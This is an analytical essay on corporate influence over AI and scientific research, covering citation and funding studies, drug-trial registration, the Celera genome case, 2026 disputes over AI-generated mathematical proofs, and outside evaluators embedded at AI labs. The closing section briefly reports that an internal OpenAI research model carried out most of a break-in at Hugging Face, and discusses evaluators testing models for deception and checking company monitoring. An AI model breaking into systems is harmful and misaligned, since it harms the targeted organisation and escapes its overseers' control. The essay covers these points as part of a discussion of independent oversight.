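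Companies also sponsor conferences and help organise them. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a big technology company. The exception was about financial services, and its organisers included four heads of AI at large banks. Organisers choose the speakers and the questions, so they can narrow a discussion without censoring anybody.

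Citations can give a company influence even over people who take none of its money. Once most researchers use a company's software or benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), a newcomer who ignores it will struggle to convince reviewers that a method is an improvement. Newcomers therefore tend to use it and cite the company's work, which makes that work look even more central.

### Whose papers researchers cite

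Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, measured this influence for five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched a public database for papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited the company with half of the paper and half of its citations.

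By this count, the companies wrote 30 per cent of the papers and received 60 per cent of the citations. These shares cover only the 11 institutions, so the companies' share of all AI research would be smaller. The researchers then used an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the six universities.

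Company papers may be cited more because they are better. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, compared 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 by the funders each paper acknowledged. The median paper had 86 citations with company funding, 44 with only public or charitable funding and 10 with no declared funding. Publicly or charitably funded papers were also cited far more than those with no declared funding, as we would expect if funders of every kind pick strong researchers.

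Companies also produce things that other researchers need. Scientists who use PyTorch, Meta's free software for building AI models, often cite the paper that introduced it, and those citations fairly reflect its usefulness. Topic doesn't seem to explain the difference in citations, because Strauss and colleagues found that a company paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1 per cent after accounting for it. They could not separate quality from fame or computing power, so we can't tell how much of this advantage is due to the quality of the papers.

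Gnewuch and Ruas also warn that company-funded research is becoming insular, but the effect is small. Company-funded researchers cited other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than average. Researchers with public funding, and those with no funding, favoured their own group even more strongly.

### What companies leave out

Strauss and colleagues' main complaint is that companies neglect harms that appear once people use a product. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight risky uses and problems, such as "clinician" or "misinformation". The search matched 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. That gap is small, and universities clearly neglect these subjects too. The differences are larger within particular topics, as this table of matching papers per 1,000 shows.

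| Topic | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
| Hospitals, clinicians and health insurance | 15 | 6 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure standards | 4 | 5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies published relatively little about misinformation and medicine, but about twice as much as universities on factual and coding errors, which annoy paying customers. Some of these figures rest on a handful of papers, and a search for "clinician" would miss a medical paper that mentions only "patients". Overall, safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' research, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'. The companies concentrated on testing models and training them to behave as intended, mostly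 before release.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gap, because the companies hold the records of how people use their products. A university can test a chatbot with invented questions, but only the chatbot's developer can see whether millions of real conversations are making users more dependent on it. As with risk tests, a company has little reason to publish such a finding.

In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) collected peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022 for a much wider range of firms, 1,771 companies that held an American AI patent. Of the 519 that had published on AI, 34.5 per cent had at least one paper on responsible AI, meaning the ethical and social effects of the technology. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with a company author rose from 29 to 37 per cent at leading general AI conferences, but stayed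 between 20 and 23 per cent at three conferences on responsible AI.

The companies' work was also narrower. Ahmed and colleagues compared the abstracts of 391 responsible-AI papers written only by company staff with those of 10,408 written only by university staff. The company papers were more often about technical problems, such as explaining a model's decisions, and less often about human rights or the environment. Company patents seldom cited any of this research. They cited 88 of the industry's own responsible-AI papers, compared with 7,532 of its conventional AI papers. However, a company can act on research about fairness without patenting anything.

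Companies can still influence a field where they publish little. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the responsible-AI conferences had a company author, and six had only company authors. That may mean companies steer the field, or that they employ some of its best researchers.

### When academics and companies write together

If companies were changing academic norms, we might see it first in teams that include both academic and company researchers. Houssard studied about 9,250 AI papers whose authors had released their code. Purely academic teams wrote about 80 per cent of them, mixed teams 15 per cent and purely industrial teams 5 per cent.

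Mixed teams chose topics much as companies did, with fewer unusual combinations of subjects. Their papers were also less likely than academic ones to be formally published. By Houssard's count, 23 per cent of academic papers eventually appeared in a journal or similar outlet, compared with 14 per cent of mixed papers and 5 per cent of industrial ones. These low figures probably miss some conference papers, so the differences between groups are more informative than the percentages themselves.

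Academics who worked only with each other covered a wider range of topics and treated their code mainly as a supplement to the paper. Houssard concludes that the two groups are converging through mixed teams, while purely academic research keeps its own norms. Mixed teams also attracted more citations and more interest in their code, so ambitious academics have a reason to join one even without a grant. But academics who already shared a company's interests may be more likely to work with it, in which case the collaboration didn't change them.

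### Ties that readers cannot see

Organised scepticism depends on readers knowing when a scientist has a stake in a result. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked how often readers could learn of such stakes in 295 papers about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They counted a paper as having an industry tie if any author had worked for or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or written a paper with their staff, within the three to five years covered by the journal's disclosure rules.

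Such a tie existed in 49 per cent of the papers, but readers could see a link to industry in only 20 per cent. Among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie. In their 2025 article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention authors who acknowledged company funding and still declared no competing interests, apparently because they didn't think it counted, so the incorrect declarations were not necessarily lies.

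Some editors and reviewers had company ties too. Academic editors with recent ties handled 35 per cent of the papers that had an academic editor, and the journals disclosed none of these ties. About 30 per cent of the 82 publicly named reviewers also had a recent tie. Some editors broke the more basic rule against handling papers by their own recent co-authors. Such papers made up 11 per cent of those handled by editors with company ties, while Bak-Coleman and colleagues found none among those handled by editors without ties.

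The researchers did not test whether these editors accepted weaker papers or favoured companies. They did find that company ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news, and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. Companies may have drawn scientists towards studying users, or may have funded scientists who were already doing so. The percentages may not hold for AI research, though many of the same companies fund both fields.

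### Experiments that only a company can repeat

Academic norms can favour companies. Scientists tend to trust large experiments, and only a social media company can change what millions of people see and measure the effect. University scientists usually need an ethics board's approval for experiments on people. Journals often waive that requirement for companies, according to the 2025 article, so even an independent team with the means to repeat a published company experiment may be unable to do so ethically.

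Outsiders also have to trust the data they receive. Meta once gave academics a large dataset about links shared on Facebook. Several papers had already used it when researchers discovered that it left out nearly half of the users whose political leanings Meta had identified. There is no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but nobody outside the company could have checked the data against another source.

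The researchers in the 2020 election project registered their plans in advance, but Meta had not told the reviewers or editors that it introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the time of the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters to a factory only while somebody measures its pollution. If the measures made Facebook less harmful than usual, the experiment could have understated the platform's normal effects. This is better evidence of company influence on conclusions than a count of grants, though it concerns social media, and Meta may have introduced the measures to protect the election.

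### The tobacco comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies to the tobacco industry, which for decades funded research to defend itself. In 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer, American cigarette makers promised in more than 400 newspapers to cooperate with those protecting public health. They set up a research council that by 1986 had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

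Much of that research was sound, but most of it had nothing to do with the effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. They also looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. The industry then cited this funding in court as proof that it had acted responsibly.

Studies of other industries link company funding to researchers' conclusions as well as their topics. Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find that second-hand smoke caused lung cancer. Drug company studies reported better results for the drugs than other studies did, and reviewers funded by soft-drink makers were more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. Some of these scientists may have held such views before they were paid, but the public still got a distorted picture.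 All these fields had peer review, so peer review alone is unlikely to protect AI research from similar distortion.

We have no comparable evidence for AI. The counts of professors' grants show an opportunity for influence, while the work by Strauss, Ahmed and Houssard concerns topics, citations and habits. The closest evidence in Abdalla and Abdalla is leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone". Google was trying to affect what a paper says, but through internal clearance rather than a grant to a university.

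The comparison with the tobacco industry is also unfair in some ways, as Abdalla and Abdalla admit. They don't accuse technology companies of plotting to corrupt science, since the tobacco industry's motives became clear only after years of lawsuits. They accept that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. They chose tobacco partly because early readers couldn't see how funding might sway research, and the example made those readers take the idea more seriously. But the example may also make readers assume the worst about AI companies before seeing the evidence.

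The best defence of company funding is that nobody else can pay for some of the work. Doctors could study smokers without a cigarette maker's help, but researchers can't train or examine a leading AI model without a great deal of computing power or its developer's permission. If researchers refused all company support, they would stay independent but know less about the models people use.

### Public money and its conditions

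Governments attach conditions to research money too, but these mostly support academic norms. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, the most frequent funder in Gnewuch and Ruas' data, required scientists to make their peer-reviewed papers free to read. American rules require ethical review of most federally funded experiments on people. Public supercomputing centres often give researchers free computing time on condition that they publish the results.

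Public and charitable funders still support far more papers than companies do. In that study, they funded about half of the conference papers without company help, while companies funded about 10 per cent. But paper counts are a poor way to compare budgets. In 2021, American government agencies other than the Department of Defense gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. These figures come from a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which Eastwood summarises in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*.

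The same article found that companies built 96 per cent of the largest AI models and 91 per cent of the leading benchmarks, and that their models were on average 29 times larger than university models. About 70 per cent of people with AI doctorates went into industry, up from 20 per cent two decades earlier. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, shows that companies were still far ahead in 2025, when they made nearly all notable models.

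Stanford HAI also estimates that the world's computing capacity for AI has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a university that keeps the same computers for three years will end up with about one thirty-sixth of its original share of that capacity. Much of the new capacity runs products rather than experiments, but companies, unlike universities, can choose to use it for research.

Ahmed suggested an international laboratory for AI, similar to CERN, where many countries share the cost of equipment for particle physics. Thompson said critics of companies need such resources because one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build a different model and compare the two.

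## When have scientists' rules bound companies?

Medical journals, genome scientists and mathematicians have each asked companies to follow scientists' rules. The journals got most of what they asked for. The genome scientists' rule never applied to their rival company, which published under terms it set itself. AI companies have met only the mathematicians' easier requests. The outcome depended less on how reasonable the rule was than on what the company needed from the scientists and what it would lose by refusing.

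### Drug trials and the medical journals

A drug company can mislead doctors with accurate papers if it publishes only its favourable trials. Suppose a useless drug has a one-in-20 chance of looking effective in any single trial. If the company runs 20 trials, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing unfavourable trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in children. The company denied the charge and settled two months later for $2.5 million.

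That September the editors of about a dozen medical journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, announced a joint rule. They would consider publishing a trial that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 only if its sponsor had entered it in a public registry before the first patient joined. The sponsor had to name the treatment, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment works. Anyone could then see that the trial existed and check whether the published paper had switched to a more favourable outcome.

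A 1997 American law required sponsors to register trials of drugs for serious diseases, but many ignored it. They took the journals' registration rule more seriously. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of trials in the main American registry rose by 73 per cent in those months, from 13,153 to 22,714. Some companies still disclosed as little as they could. The primary outcome was left blank in 24 per cent of the 2,670 studies that industry registered in that period.

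Drug companies needed journals to sell their drugs, though not to get them approved, because regulators judge data that companies send them directly. Doctors choose what to prescribe, and many trust a paper in a leading journal far more than a sales representative. The *New England Journal of Medicine* sold more than 900,000 reprints of one article about the painkiller Vioxx, most of them to its manufacturer, Merck. The journals earned good money from such orders, so they risked losing income too. By acting together, they made sure that a company turned away by one of them could not go to the next.

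The rule was also hard to evade because companies had to register a trial before enrolling the first patient, when they couldn't know whether it would succeed. To be sure it could publish good results, a company had to register every trial that might produce them. Registration was a small burden, because although it showed competitors what the company was testing, the company had usually patented the molecule already.

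The journals had no power over a company that was willing not to publish. It could register a trial, dislike the result and never submit a paper. In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring sponsors of most trials beyond the earliest stage to register them and, if the drug was approved, to post a summary of the results within a year of collecting the main data. The government could fine sponsors that didn't comply up to $10,000 a day.

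Compliance with the results rule was poor for years. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson and colleagues, 2015) examined 13,327 trials that the law probably covered. Only 13.4 per cent had reported results within a year, and 38.3 per cent had reported them at all by September 2013. Companies reported 17 per cent of their trials on time, compared with 5.7 per cent for trials funded mainly by academic institutions and other non-federal sources. Some of the late trials had a legal reason for delay, so these figures overstate how many broke the law. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report under stricter regulations. Only 41 per cent had reported on time and 64 per cent had reported at all, yet the government had not fined anyone.

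The journals were lax as well. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 published trials and found that sponsors had adequately registered fewer than half. Of the adequately registered trials, 31 per cent showed a discrepancy between the registered and published outcomes. The threat of refusal was enough to fill the registry, but many editors evidently failed to compare each paper with its entry.

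### Celera and the human genome

In February 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA, met in Bermuda. They agreed that laboratories would post every assembled stretch of more than about 1,000 DNA letters within 24 hours, long before anyone wrote a paper. They wanted to stop laboratories from hoarding or patenting sequences. The Bermuda rules worked because the main funders, including the American government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, made rapid release a condition of their grants.

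Celera had no such grant. The biologist Craig Venter started the company in 1998 to sequence the genome faster than the public project and sell subscriptions to the resulting database. Celera could download the project's new data every day and combine them with its own, but the project could not see Celera's data. The scientists who followed communalism most strictly were therefore helping a competitor that did not follow it.

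Celera still wanted a scientific paper, which would bring its staff credit and assure customers that the sequence was sound. Journals normally required authors to deposit DNA sequences in a public database, where anyone could use them for any purpose. *Science* made an exception for *The Sequence of the Human Genome* (Venter and colleagues, 2001) and let Celera keep the data on its own website. Academics could download up to a million letters a week for free. At that rate, downloading all 2.9 billion letters would have taken about 56 years. Those who wanted more needed their institution to sign a promise not to sell or redistribute the data. Company scientists had to subscribe or agree to use the data only to check the paper.

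Leaders of the public project objected and sent their own paper to *Nature*. The editors of *Science* defended the exception by arguing that the work would otherwise stay hidden, and *Nature* later made a similar argument for publishing AlphaFold 3 without its code. They had a point, since academics could now examine a sequence that Celera might have shown only to customers. But *Science* agreed to publish the paper, which was all Celera needed from the journal, before the company gave up control of the data.

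In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that for a time only Celera had sequenced with genes that the public project had already released. She estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on its genes by 20 to 30 per cent, and the gap remained after the public project had sequenced those genes too. Celera stopped selling subscriptions in 2005 and put its data in the public database. It did so because the public project had given away a similar product, leaving little to charge for, and not because any scientific body had forced it to.

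### What mathematicians asked for in 2026

Mathematicians began drafting rules on AI before AI companies had solved the most famous problems in mathematics. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026, grew out of a conference in the Netherlands the previous September. Its working group asked mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, find and cite the human work behind a result, and reserve authorship for people. It also asked professional bodies to insist on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases and blog posts only as supplements. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and 4,445 people have signed it.

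The working group wrote that mathematicians have "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making" that increasingly affects their subject. It could ask companies to meet the standards mathematicians expect of colleagues, and ask mathematicians to consider those standards when choosing tools and partners, but it proposed no penalty for companies.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems but argued that companies were harming mathematics by using those problems as a benchmark. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that one signatory, Terence Tao, had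 appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before. The statement had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

The medallists described a problem and left the remedy to others. In 2005, a drug company could read exactly what it had to do and what would happen if it didn't. An AI company that fully agreed with the medallists' statement would still have to guess how many problems it might solve, how long to wait before announcing the solutions, and who would object if it guessed wrong.

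### How a computer replaced the referees

Referees in mathematics used to have real power over anyone with a surprising result. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof about the densest way to stack spheres, part of which relied on long computer calculations. A panel of referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then spent more than a decade leading a project to have a computer check every step.

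Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, makes this kind of check much more routine. A person or an AI model writes out the definitions, the statement and every step of the proof. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails, regardless of who wrote it.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that

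if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note on his own website and, on the same day, 17 million lines of Lean. A referee who read one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would finish in about 16 years, but checking the proof didn't require reading every line. A sceptic only needed to confirm that the Lean statement meant the same as the Riemann Hypothesis, that the proof relied on no extra assumptions, and that the kernel accepted it. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

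More proofs followed within days. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1970s conjecture about which formulas are hard to compute, both with Lean versions. OpenAI then settled how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Mathematicians could rely on all of these results without waiting for a journal.

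Checking a proof in Lean is a great advantage for a company, which doesn't have to persuade an editor, answer a referee's request for more detail or explain how its model found the proof. Sceptics benefit too, because they can run the check themselves instead of trusting the company. On the narrow question of whether a theorem is true, Lean serves organised scepticism better than most referees could.

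The weak point is the translation into Lean, as the Leiden working group warned. Lean's standard library, for instance, defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, which is convenient for programmers. A user can therefore easily prove in Lean that the equation 1/x = 0 has a solution, although on paper it has none. The kernel would accept the proof, and somebody who read only the English summary would be misled. This risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement is short and uses standard definitions. It grows when a proof concerns a new theory with hundreds of its own definitions, since experts have to read them all.

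### Why a true answer is not enough

Tao and the other medallists called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They did not claim that the companies' proofs were wrong. For most of history, solving problems was a good proxy, because anyone who solved a famous one had usually discovered a new idea that others could simplify, teach and use elsewhere. A company that aims only for the answer can produce a correct proof from which people learn little.

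In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) writes that mathematicians publish lists of open problems as an invitation to others, and that whoever solves one is expected to help everyone else understand the solution and, if possible, suggest new problems. Cohn spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her ideas opened up new work for him and for others. Technical debt is programmers' term for the extra work a quick fix leaves for later. In Cohn's view, current AI models are much better at finding proofs than at explaining them, and often leave a mess of calculations for other people to clean up.

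The work of explaining an AI proof may never get done, because mathematicians give less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it. The company gets publicity as soon as it announces the proof, while the explanation can take months or years and is left to universities. Cohn expects these norms to change, perhaps quickly. If hiring committees began to reward a clear account of an AI proof as they reward a new theorem, it would be easier to get this work done, though universities would still be doing it rather than the company.

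Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In a reply published by Proofs and Prompts, he agrees that mathematics is about understanding but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, have changed before. Mathematicians accepted computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He sees nothing necessarily wrong with an AI proof that takes a community of mathematicians to interpret.

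The historical record supports Nguyen's view of standards of proof, but his village needs people with the time and motive to take part. The classification took decades, and the professors who wrote it depended on explaining it for their salaries and reputations. If companies release results faster than anyone can understand them, unexplained results will accumulate. A verified proof can't settle this disagreement, which is about what research companies should do and how fast.

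### Credit for a proof that nobody wrote

The Leiden working group wanted credit and responsibility to stay with people, but AI companies have followed their own practices. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

When OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and computer science, it defended its approach to authorship in a passage that *Quick clarification on authorship* reproduces. OpenAI argued that putting a human name on a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent where the proof came from. Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions, and they took responsibility for correctness. This argument about honesty is reasonable, because under the human-only rule a person who typed one request can end up signing a proof they could never have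 found.

The case for the rule rests on accountability. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many of the leading computer science journals, requires every author to be an identifiable human who takes full responsibility for the work. It doesn't allow collective authorship either, so neither "OpenAI" nor "Claude" can be listed as an author. Software can't respond to readers' concerns, and it has no career to lose if a citation is missing. One of the Leiden authors complained that OpenAI was claiming "all responsibility and no credit", which they considered a clever political move.

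The ACM can refuse a paper without a human author, but that penalty was designed for people who need publications. A university mathematician who can't publish may not get a job. OpenAI gets publicity for its models from a famous proof, and it gets this before a journal could reject the paper.

Lean can't resolve disputes about credit, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whose idea it was. In the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of pressing him not to name a co-author from Anthropic on related work, and asked whether the company had drawn on what he had typed into its coding tool, Codex. *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026) reports this second-hand. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett) reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Outsiders can't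 check either account without the company's records.

Sizov describes the fear that a company could spot a promising approach and spend tens of millions of dollars to finish the proof before the mathematicians who devised the approach. Even if this fear is unfounded, a mathematician who believes it has good reason to stop talking about unfinished work. If that happened, companies would have weakened communalism among academics without breaking any rule that academics could enforce.

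People can agree that a result is true and still dispute its significance. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. A proof assistant's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes its stated theorem, but people have to decide whether that theorem was the one worth proving.

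### Where the companies gave way

Protest did change one event. In August 2026, students at the California Institute of Technology planned a "Mathathon" at which 100 teams would use AI to try to solve open problems. Anthropic gave them the $1 million in computing credits they asked for, and OpenAI matched it. Thousands of people then signed an open letter against the event. OpenAI dropped its sponsorship, and Anthropic and the organisers agreed to end the company's involvement, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. With help from Tao, the students and their critics settled on a different contest, in which teams look for new proofs of old results and some spend two months writing them up with mentors.

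The companies lost very little by leaving, however, and they went on solving problems on their own. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical documents at once. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026), which mathematicians had founded a month earlier, called this "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". It said that OpenAI had ignored its own mathematical advisers, who had opened their first statement by saying that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. AHM urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Ten days later OpenAI pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation, which may do some good but doesn't slow the releases. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents the pledge as a response to the backlash.

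A boycott would be difficult to organise. Brian Zhao, one of the Mathathon students, pointed out that about 2,000 people had signed the letter against the event and about as many had applied to compete or judge. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share had risen from only 4 per cent in April. Some of that rise may reflect greater honesty, which the Leiden group had asked for, but much of it is probably greater use. A mathematician who relies on a company's model every day will find it harder to boycott the company.

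The companies did follow the most basic rule of mathematics, which is to show the proof. OpenAI's October release included full manuscripts, and the November results came with complete Lean files that anyone could download. This disclosure was real, but the companies gave up little by it. A rival could learn almost nothing from a finished proof about how to train the model that found it, and few people would have believed a claim to have solved the Riemann hypothesis without a proof. The same companies kept secret the methods behind their December cryptography findings, which would have been dangerous to publish.

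Companies have been slower to explain their systems. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its model AlphaProof had solved three hard competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later, as Scientific American notes. Jim Portegies, who convened the Leiden working group, said that commercial interest in AI proofs was sending researchers "behind closed doors".

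### What gave the rules their force

| | Drug trials | Human genome | Mathematics in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule demanded | Register each trial before the first patient joins | Release new DNA sequence within 24 hours | Credit people, explain results, use peer-reviewed outlets |
| What companies needed from scientists | Journal papers that doctors would trust | Scientific credit and proof of quality | Belief that the proofs were correct |
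| What refusal cost | Publication in any of the leading journals | Nothing, once *Science* made an exception | Some goodwill, possibly some recruits |
| What happened | Registrations rose 73 per cent in five months; a law followed | Celera published but kept control of its data until 2005 | Companies released full proofs and ignored most other requests |

A company will usually obey a scientific rule if

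q × L > C

where L is what it loses if scientists refuse to deal with it, q is the chance that they really will refuse, and C is the cost of obeying. For a drug company in 2005, L could be a large part of a drug's sales, q was high because the main journals had committed themselves together, and C was some paperwork and a little information for competitors. For Celera, L may have been substantial, but *Science* brought q close to zero. For OpenAI and Anthropic in mathematics, Lean has made L small, because they can now prove that they are right without anyone's approval.

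It also helped that people could detect violations of the drug rule. An editor could look for the registration number, and the hospitals and patients involved knew that a trial had taken place. Otherwise, nobody could have enforced the rule. Companies had to register each trial before they knew its result, so they could not register only their successes.

A frontier AI company with a new model to sell meets almost none of these conditions. Its customers can try the model, so they don't wait for a journal's opinion the way doctors do with a drug. Suppose that a favourable paper in *Nature* would add $5 million to the company's sales, but the journal would certainly reject it unless it described the training method. If that description shortened the company's lead by two months, and each month were worth $50 million, complying would cost $100 million, 20 times as much as losing the paper. However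 firm the journal was, the company would publish a system card on its own website instead. Journals wouldn't gain much by acting together either, because q is already 1 in this example and L is too small.

An AI company trains its model in its own data centres, with its own staff, so outsiders may not know that a training run or safety test took place. Scientists could set up a registry where companies listed their planned safety tests before training began. Like the registry for drug trials, it would address selective reporting, such as a developer running 20 tests and reporting only the best ones. But an AI company could skip registration and still launch its model on schedule, whereas a drug company that did so could lose the paper it needed to persuade doctors.

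## What can enforce disclosure and outside review at AI companies?

An AI company can ignore a voluntary registry of safety tests as easily as it can ignore a journal. Making it disclose more requires someone who can see its internal records or impose a penalty large enough to matter. Outside evaluators now see some of those records, and governments in California and Europe can fine companies.

Peer review is a useful standard for judging these arrangements. The DeepSeek and AlphaFold papers showed that referees see only what a company sends them, that they can't stop it from releasing a model, and that a company that refuses their requests risks at most having its paper rejected.

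### Evaluators who work inside the company

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside testing of its models before release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it named the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers of its o3 model. But METR had little time to test it, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and warned that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough to manage its risks.

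Evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. A test of the finished model also cannot show whether the company monitors its models properly.

AI companies have shown evaluators more this year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI.

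METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's team saw internal test results, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

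Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic cut most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to tell readers about the cuts. The evaluators had seen far more than a journal referee would, but readers had to take much of the argument on trust.

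Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the first four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for a review by Transluce, a non-profit. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models and some of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. OpenAI approves the members of the team, decides whether they get more access and can request cuts to their report. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control and will publish a list of the requests that OpenAI declined.

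But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. This is a serious gap. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, which could amount to two years of labour, far more than referees spend on a paper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes conditions that let OpenAI remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.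 If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal but not the story.

Critics told NPR that this fell well short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks employees are important because they point out what evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such work, that evaluators could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them.

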